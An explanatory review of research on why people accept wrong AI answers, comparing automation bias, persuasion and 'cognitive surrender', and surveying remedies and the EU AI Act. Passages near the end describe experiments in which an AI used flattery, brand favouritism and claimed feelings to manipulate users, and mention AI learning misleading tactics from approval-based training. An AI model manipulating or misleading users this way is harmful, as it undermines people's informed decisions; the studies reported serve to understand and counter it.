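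Similar factors mattered with older machines. The students in the 1999 flight experiment were busy with a joystick, and they followed more wrong directives if they thought the aid made them more accurate. If the same causes produce the same mistakes, a new name seems unnecessary. Mosier and Skitka's definition also doesn't specify what form a machine's output takes, so a paragraph of reasons could be a cue, just as a warning light is. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) takes roughly this view. It discusses advice from language models under the heading of automation bias, and adds that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible.

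But effort and attitude would also matter if people were weighing the AI's reasons, since someone who likes AI may judge its arguments generously. A person may also leave a wrong annotation in place without believing it, because fixing it is tedious.

Another example in the safety report is harder to call automation bias. When people wrote with a chatbot's help, the opinions in their text and their own opinions both moved towards those the model suggested. The report describes this as a similar pattern, but these people may have found the suggestions convincing, or persuaded themselves of a view by writing it down.

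### The case for persuasion

The best argument for persuasion is that the content of an AI's reasons can change what people believe. Conspiracy believers changed their minds much less when the AI gave its verdict without evidence or reasoning. People also accepted fewer of Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Deference to machines alone does not explain either result.

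Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose treating an AI's explanations of its own answers as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as faithful records of how it reached them. They cite findings that people often find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and suggest that the resulting trust may foster automation bias. Persuasion would then come first and lead to automation bias over time. For example, a user might read an AI's first ten explanations, find them all convincing and stop reading them. An experiment that tested each answer separately would not detect this change.

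The main difficulty for the persuasion view is that people often accept answers given without reasons. With Theta, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers only modestly.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that AI has changed how people reason. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), to which they add AI as an external System 3. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

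Shaw and Nave consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission. In their view, a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. But Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias already describes a machine's output replacing a person's own thinking, and the two errors are only results of that replacement. A more distinctive claim is that users may mistake the AI's reasoning for their own and not know they have deferred.

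*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers a historical argument for the new term. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people faster without the decline in retained knowledge that the paper reports for generative AI. Its explanation is that the older tools left the reasoning to the student. This is some evidence that AI replaces more of people's thinking than earlier tools did, but the paper is about learning, not about whether people accept wrong answers.

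Shaw and Nave tested their theory with seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o within the survey. Hidden instructions randomly made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

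In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the AI. The second had 485 participants, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each problem. The third had 450 participants, and about half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they were right. Everyone in the second and third experiments also solved one problem without AI. With a small extra online sample, the combined analysis covered 1,372 people.

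The table shows the percentage of problems people solved. For the second experiment, the two columns with AI include only the 315 people who consulted it at least twice.

| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2, 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

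The abstract reports a gain of 25 percentage points in the first experiment when the AI was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong, although the percentages give a loss of about 14. These figures include problems on which people ignored the AI. People consulted it on just over half of the problems, and then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

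The time limit made people less accurate with or without AI, perhaps partly because the researchers counted missed deadlines as wrong answers. It did not make people who consulted the AI more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they followed 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

Pay and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without pay or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right ones. By the signal detection calculation used for explanations, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the threshold for accepting an answer changed much less. Many participants could evidently tell a wrong answer from a right one when they had a reason to try. The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Feedback could have taught people that the AI was unreliable, or that the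 obvious answer to these problems is usually wrong.

Even with pay and feedback, people scored 19 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. Without pay or feedback, they scored 12 points lower. The larger drop with pay and feedback could be due to chance, but it would make sense, because people who would do better alone have more right answers to lose.

### What the surrender experiments leave open

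Shaw and Nave report that the AI in their experiments gave a short rationale with both right and wrong answers. No group saw answers without a rationale, so the experiments can't distinguish people who ignored the rationale from people who read it and found it convincing.

Shaw and Nave classify both groups as having surrendered. When people consulted the AI and received a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time across the experiments, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the answer and solved the problem themselves. Shaw and Nave counted this as offloading, which is odd because someone who works out their own answer has delegated very little. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

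The rate at which people followed wrong answers also overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. In the first experiment, participants who worked alone got 54% of the problems wrong. If the AI affected only people who consulted it, the 14-point loss across all problems becomes about 27 points among those who did. So people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they received, but would have been right without the AI in only about 27 of those cases.

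Differences between participants are similarly ambiguous. Those who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, as expected if they were deferring to it. Those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer, but they may have been better at spotting a bad argument, more inclined to check, or both.

There is some evidence that a careful reader would often have noticed the problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had language models defend assigned positions, including a false answer to a similar puzzle, that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 (it does so on day 9). The models gave up this position 54% of the time, which suggests that it is hard to defend coherently. That makes it more plausible that many of Shaw and Nave's participants did not work through the rationale. However, a short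 rationale can skip the step that doesn't work, and the reader's own intuition may fill the gap.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, define epistemia as a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user has an answer and a feeling of knowing something, but has not judged the answer. The harm they have in mind is that nobody evaluated the claim, so epistemia can occur even when the answer is right.

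They deny that epistemia reduces to automation bias. They argue that automation bias presupposes a system that could in principle deserve trust as something that forms and revises beliefs, and that a language model could not. But the monitoring aid in the 1999 flight experiment had no beliefs either. Psychologists developed the concept of automation bias for machines like that, and it requires only that a machine can be more or less reliable.

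Their argument also depends on the strong claim that language models have no internal signal of their own reliability. The study by Steyvers and colleagues suggests otherwise, since the models' internal confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Epistemia is more useful for describing the situation chatbots create, in which one finished answer replaces a list of sources to compare. Its account of what happens in a user's mind is close to cue deference, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute people's susceptibility to their habit of treating fluency and confidence as signs of truth.

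A new name does not always mean a new theory. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a name much like Shaw and Nave's, but they argue that very fluent interfaces induce automation bias.

### A mixture of cases

On factual questions, people often accepted an AI's answer without any supporting argument, but on conspiracy theories they did not, which suggests a mixture of automation bias and persuasion.

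This view risks explaining any result after the fact, a common complaint about the elaboration likelihood model too. To be testable, it has to specify in advance who will defer and who will need convincing. A reasonable version is that people mostly defer when they have no firm opinion and can't judge the reasons, and mostly need convincing when they have a firm opinion or know the subject. Different tests should also sort individuals the same way, so the people who can explain the AI's argument should be the ones who keep believing its answer after learning that the AI is unreliable.

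### Six tests

Six tests could help separate these views. The table shows what each view implies for a wrong answer that comes with reasons. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will rarely reject the AI's answer, will give short justifications and will feel too confident. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Test | Automation bias | Persuasion | Surrender or epistemia | Mixture |
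|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a less trusted source for the same text | Acceptance falls sharply | Little change | Falls (surrender) or changes little (epistemia) | Falls most among people with no firm opinion |
| Remove the reasons | Little change | Falls sharply | Falls somewhat, since a bare answer is less fluent | Falls most among people with a firm opinion |
| Weaken the reasons but keep them fluent | Little change | Falls if readers can see the flaw | Little change | Falls most among people who know the subject |
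| Discredit the source afterwards | Belief collapses | Belief mostly survives | Belief may survive, because it feels like the user's own | Survives in people who can explain the argument |
| Ask for the argument in the user's own words | User gives only the answer | User can explain it | User gives a short, confident justification | Some can explain it |
| Ask a related question | The mistake does not spread | The mistake spreads | The mistake does not spread | Spreads in people who can explain the argument |

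The first three tests compare groups, so they can show how much the source or the reasons affect acceptance overall, but not why a particular person accepted an answer. The last three examine people who have already accepted one.

**Changing the source.** Researchers could attribute the reason about the coasts to an AI, a geography teacher or an online commenter who is often wrong. They have run versions of this test with AI-written text, but most covered conspiracy beliefs and moral dilemmas and compared an AI with a human adviser people also trust. That comparison is a weak test of trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that people's willingness to take an AI's advice depends more on how competent it seems than on whether it seems to have feelings. A good test would therefore vary the source's apparent competence. It would also need both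 good and bad reasons, because a trusted source can make the same reason look better.

One test is to remove or weaken the AI's reasons. In the Lima example, one group would see only "yes" and another would see the irrelevant reason about population. Researchers have removed AI explanations many times, but have weakened them less often and less cleanly. Marusich and colleagues, for example, mainly changed the style of the explanations.

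Comparing answers with and without reasons measures how many extra people the reasons persuade, which may be fewer than the number who believe the answer because of them. Suppose that 100 people in each group initially know that Lima is not west of Miami. After seeing the AI's answer, 30 switch to "yes" when it comes without a reason, 32 when it comes with the reason about population, and 50 when it comes with the reason about the coasts. The reason about the coasts has then persuaded about 20 people who would not have switched otherwise. But the other 30 were not necessarily deferring to the AI. Some may have pictured the map and found the argument convincing, even though they would also have accepted the answer without it.

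Discrediting the source afterwards could help distinguish people who trusted the AI's answer from people who were persuaded by its argument. After someone accepts that Lima is west of Miami, the researchers would reveal that the AI had chosen its answer at random. A reader who relied only on the AI's "yes" would then have no reason to believe the claim, but one who had pictured the map would still have that as a reason.

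Someone who learned from the AI which coast each city is on should now doubt those facts too, so the researchers would need to confirm them with an atlas. If the reason had been the invented longitude, belief should collapse even in a reader who had thought about it carefully. People also sometimes keep believing a claim after its source has lost credibility, so the experiment needs a comparison group that saw only the answer, without a reason. None of the experiments on AI answers discussed so far included this step.

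**Restating the argument.** Asking a user to explain why Lima is west of Miami would show whether they took in the reason. But the 1981 exam experiment showed that remembering a reason is different from being convinced by it. A better test would raise an objection, such as that South America lies further east than North America, and ask the user to answer it.

Research on learning comes close to this test. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which people learned about a topic with either Google or an AI and then advised a friend without help. Those who had used the AI gave shorter, less distinctive advice and had learned less. They also felt less ownership of what they knew, which counts somewhat against Shaw and Nave's suggestion that people come to see an AI's reasoning as their own. However, participants did not have to decide whether to accept a wrong answer.

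**Asking a related question.** Someone convinced by the argument about the coasts has learned a false rule and should apply it to other questions. Panama City, on the Pacific side of Panama, is slightly east of Colón, on the Atlantic side, because the country bends. A user who had learned the rule would probably say that Panama City is west of Colón. Many people would say so anyway, so researchers would also need to ask people who had never seen the AI's answer. The decline in knowledge in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* is indirect evidence on this point, since students who had followed an AI's working should have retained more of it. The paper doesn't show whether people apply a false argument to other questions, and none of the experiments on wrong AI answers discussed here tested that.

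### Why reading time and self-report are not enough

Timing how long people read, or asking them why they accepted the answer, would be easier. Both methods are useful, but neither alone can show whether they accepted it because of automation bias or persuasion.

Reading time alone does not reliably distinguish persuasion from deference. The reason about the coasts takes a few seconds to read, and someone with a rough map in mind could find it convincing at once. Someone else, confused or distracted, might look at it for half a minute and then accept the answer because they assumed the AI probably knew better.

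People may also misreport why they accepted an answer. A user who accepted it on reading "yes" may then read the reason, find it sensible and sincerely report that it convinced them. If Shaw and Nave are right that people may not know when they have deferred, asking them would miss the cases that matter most. The trolley experiment also suggests that people can find an argument plausible without it affecting their choice. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because trusting an AI and being convinced by its argument should both make people surer.

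Logs of on-screen behaviour can rule out some explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that people's behaviour during a conversation can reveal overreliance that the final result of the task does not. If a log shows that a user copied the "yes" before the reason appeared, the reason cannot have persuaded them. But a log showing that the reason was on the screen for 20 seconds first does not establish whether the user weighed it, skimmed it or didn't read it.

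## Whether the classification changes which remedies work

In theory, the reason people accept wrong AI answers affects which remedies will help, so a designer who wants fewer people to accept them needs to know that reason. People who accept an answer because the AI gave it have not used what they already know, so making them think about the question should help. People convinced by a bad argument have already thought about it, and thinking more about the same text may leave them just as convinced. They probably need evidence that the text left out.

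In the Lima example, the reader who stopped at "yes" might do better if the chatbot first asked for their own answer. They would say no, see that the AI disagreed and have to choose between the two answers. The reader who pictured the map would need different help, such as the two longitudes or a reminder that South America lies further east than North America.

The elaboration likelihood model implies that making people think could backfire, because thinking increases agreement with arguments that seem strong. Suppose 100 people accept the wrong answer about Lima, 60 because they defer to the AI and 40 because the argument about the coasts convinces them. A new interface makes all of them work through the argument, and half of the 60 now reject the answer. Acceptance falls from 100 to 70, but the argument now convinces all 70, and the 30 who used to defer may be harder to correct than before.

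What people think about also matters. Readers use their own knowledge when they work out where Lima is, but studying the AI's argument may add nothing to that knowledge.

### Deciding first and other forcing steps

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make users think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause can interrupt a hasty decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of these designs with AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how many carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, the AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates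 and suggested replacing something else.

With the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. The forcing designs required them to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: give their own answer, which they could then revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, participants picked it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs reversed a little less than half of the drop in correct answers.

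Across all the questions, people did about equally well with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing designs (57%). Because the AI was right three times out of four, these averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. By this rough calculation, the benefit disappeared because a gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong barely outweighs a loss of 5 points on the rest. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

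The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Thinking was also likely to help in this task, because anyone who looked at the photograph could see the food that the AI had missed. The explanations were numerical estimates, not arguments in prose. The results therefore fit the idea that thinking helps people who defer, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps people who have read a persuasive argument.

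Buçinca and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing may mostly benefit people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. But they improved by 21 points at finding the ingredient, compared with 17 for the other participants, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the warning suggests.

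Later tests have had mixed results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. In one, people judging a defendant's guilt agreed with wrong AI suggestions more often when they saw the suggestion before forming their own judgement. In another, doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, but its mistakes also influenced them more. Doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes held on to it when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

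One possible reason for the difference is that deciding first only helps people who have something to base a decision on. A photograph of a meal contains the answer, but a psychiatric case history may not. Someone who had to guess has little reason to defend the guess against an AI that sounds knowledgeable.

### Responsibility and warnings

Making people responsible for a decision should help if they have been careless. It should do less for people who checked the argument and found it convincing, because they already think they have been careful. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They cite an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI's help. Emphasising the participants' responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations.

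That conclusion is too strong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Telling people that a decision is their responsibility may have much less effect than making them expect to justify it to someone. Neither experiment used an AI that argued for its answers, so neither shows whether accountability helps people resist a convincing explanation.

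Warnings about errors worked better in the hiring experiment. Participants who knew that the AI could be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. In another experiment in the review, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In a third experiment, feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

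These results are not surprising, since a general warning or accuracy figure tells users how often an AI is wrong but not which answers are wrong. (Wording that matches the AI's confidence in each answer could help with that.)

The review's evidence does not show whether people deferred to the AI or were persuaded by it, because most of its studies measured only how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti find that explanations alone are often not enough and recommend designs that get people to check for themselves, which is sensible in either case.

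### Three interventions with a language model

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on prose advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice. The advice on the logic questions was equally likely to be right or wrong.

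One group saw GPT-4o's ordinary answer and explanation. For the others, the researchers made one change:

- They added a disclaimer, identical on every answer, reminding people to verify the information.
- They highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- They left the answer implicit, so that people saw the argument but had to work out which option it supported.

The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the AI's. It shows how often they switched to the AI's answer, and the discrimination and acceptance threshold calculated from those rates as in the section on explanations.

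| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

People who saw the ordinary advice followed more than half of the wrong advice even though they had already answered the question themselves. Answering first is therefore no guarantee against accepting wrong answers, at least on hard questions. (Initially, participants got only 36% right.)

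Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seem to have reduced how often people followed right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Highlighting mostly raised people's threshold for following advice.

The disclaimer had the best result, which is odd because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong answers. If it helped people tell right advice from wrong, it must have made them examine the arguments or the questions more carefully. That would suggest that many people who followed wrong advice were not firmly convinced by it and could see the problem when they looked again. It would be risky to rely on this, however, because the increase in following right advice was not significant on its own and the overall improvement only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues also acknowledge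 that users may stop noticing a permanent disclaimer.

None of the interventions significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice about the beans. When people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards a worse estimate than their own fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards a better one also fell, from 91% to 67%. Requiring people to do a step themselves can make them ignore an argument as well as think about it, and some people here may not have bothered to do the sum.

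### Evidence without a recommendation

If people are convinced by one-sided arguments, the obvious remedy is to show them the other side. In the experiments described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but they also accepted fewer right answers.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more radical change. He objects that forcing steps still leave the user dealing with the machine's recommendation, because the explanation covers only that option. A doctor who waits 30 seconds and then reads why the AI suspects disease A has learned nothing about disease C. His alternative, evaluative AI, makes no recommendation. It offers evidence for and against each plausible option, and the user decides which to explore. The user then has no recommendation to defer to and can see evidence on both sides.

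*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this proposal with 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. One group worked alone. The others saw a statistical model's recommendation, its evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative AI group saw no recommendation but could click a button to open the evidence on each side.

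The study scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Help given | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 |

The differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that evaluative AI made people perform worse, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. Only 63% of the participants who used evaluative AI looked at the evidence in every round. When explaining their decisions, participants in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the people, while those who worked alone mentioned 3.1. Kornowicz suggests that the group may have left some of the thinking to the AI even though it made no recommendation.

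The study is a weak test of whether counterevidence helps people resist a persuasive wrong answer. It doesn't report separate results for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The model scored 0.178, not much better than people working alone, so its help could not have improved their estimates much. The evidence for and against also came from the same model and mostly reinterpreted facts that participants could already see. If the model gave too much weight to someone's university degree, its evidence would have the same fault.

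Another 2024 experiment, by Le and colleagues, did find a benefit from giving people evidence about each option instead of a recommendation. According to Kornowicz, people who classified house prices as low, medium or high made better decisions with the evidence and took no longer. The task involved only six facts, and the system showed some evidence by default, which may have made the evidence easier to use.

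### Putting the sources within reach

Counterevidence can come from sources other than the AI's own account. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people considered eight factual claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

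Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The table shows how often people used the AI's verdict.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, whatever they saw. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Rejecting a verdict was also easier because participants could choose more research instead of finding the right answer.

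Still, almost all participants opened at least one document during the experiment, and 64% opened both for every claim. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, most participants who had links never opened any. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, one click away, which may explain much of the difference.

Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. An explanation can therefore take the place of checking the sources, which is close to the definition of automation bias. This can happen even when people read the explanation carefully and are persuaded by it.

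### Questions, partial explanations and easy checks

A question can direct attention to the weak point of an argument. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that people judged information better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. A chatbot could ask, "Does being on the Pacific coast always put a city west of one on the Atlantic side?" Readers who had skipped the reason would then have to consider it, and those who had found it convincing would notice the assumption it depended on.

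Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, although participants thought the other question was more helpful. Asking both appeared to be no better and possibly worse, so the effect apparently depended on more than how much people had to think.

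This remedy requires someone to know what to ask. An AI that has itself made the mistake about the coasts may not generate the question that would expose it. A general request to look for assumptions avoids this problem but leaves more of the work to the user.

Partial explanations instead leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that users have to work out the rest themselves. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with no explanation, but fewer still with a full one.

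Theta's explanations had the opposite effect, making people accept more wrong answers. The results probably differ because people can check a path or a spelling correction on the spot, but not a claim about the water content of lungs.

Research using mazes supports this interpretation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation simple, such as a highlighted path. They made no difference when the maze was hard and the explanation complex, or when both were easy. People seem to check an AI's work when that takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. For the Lima question, a map with both cities marked would probably reduce overreliance more than a longer discussion of coasts.

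### Warnings about persuasive tactics

Another remedy aimed at persuasion is to teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, which found that such training improved people's judgement of information without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, training people to spot emotional manipulation did not help them tell true from false unless it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

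Their own experiment tested warnings in conversations with AI. The two tasks were planning a trip and researching a work presentation, and the AI used tactics such as flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human feelings. A separate program monitored the conversation and showed warnings through an animated dog. Of the 150 participants, some had no help, some learned about the tactics in advance, and others saw a warning when the program detected a tactic. Half of those with help also had to write a response.

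Without help, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that came with a manipulative tactic. Warnings shown when a tactic was detected reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Advance training did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a written response.

The warnings did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and reported awareness did not differ significantly between groups. So people followed fewer recommendations without showing that they understood what was wrong with them. They may have been deferring to the warnings. If so, the warnings would protect people only as long as the program issuing them was accurate.

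The compliance figures also cover only recommendations with a manipulative tactic, so they do not show whether the warnings discourage people from following good advice. The tactics mostly differ from a plausible bad argument, so a program that looks for flattery or pretended feelings would not flag the argument about the coasts.

### Remedies that do not depend on the diagnosis

These results match the predictions only loosely. Forcing steps helped people find a food that the AI had missed but apparently didn't help them judge psychiatric risk, although both tests involved following an AI's recommendation. Presenting evidence for and against helped in one experiment but not in another. A real-time warning about persuasion may have worked because people deferred to a second machine.

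Whether a remedy works may depend less on the classification than on whether users can compare the answer with something other than the AI's argument for it. The photograph of the meal, the documents behind a verdict and the highlighted path through a maze all make this possible. They help both people who would have accepted the answer without thinking and people whom the argument has convinced. Without such a check, users who are made to think harder have much less evidence for judging the answer.

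The classification should still matter in one common situation, when a chatbot gives a plausible argument and the user has no sources at hand. A pause might help the person who would have stopped at "yes", but the person who pictured the map might just picture it again. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback made them better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, but those puzzles contained all the information needed to find the mistake.

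None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Researchers could give people a wrong answer with no reason, an obviously bad reason or a plausible bad reason, and make half of each group think before accepting it. If the classification matters, making people think first should help least when the reason is plausible, and adding a source that contradicts it should help much more. If thinking first helps every group equally, designers could largely ignore the classification. The experiment would also need to include correct answers, so that a remedy could not succeed just by making people reject everything.

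### Automation bias and manipulation in EU law

The classification may matter more to lawyers, because the European Union's AI Act treats automation bias as a matter of human oversight and manipulation as a prohibited practice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. "Over-relying" is broad enough to include a doctor who studied the AI's reasons and was convinced by them, so Article 14 covers both deference and persuasion.

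Article 5 can apply to any AI system, but it bans manipulation only if the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

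Neither article covers the wrong answer about Lima, because a general chatbot answering a geography question is not a high-risk system and a factual error about coasts is not a purposefully manipulative technique. Even a convincing argument that led someone to make a harmful medical decision would not necessarily break Article 5, because people can be persuaded by bad reasons without being manipulated. It is harder to say whether Article 5 applies to an AI that has learned misleading tactics from training on human approval. The ban covers unintended effects, but it is debatable whether a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative if nobody chose it.

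The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on oversight have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

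Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together. The experiments partly support this criticism. In the hiring study, telling people that an AI could be wrong made them check more. But in the conversations with manipulative tactics, the people who resisted best were no more aware of the tactics than anyone else. An overseer who knows about automation bias but has no independent evidence may still be unable to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.
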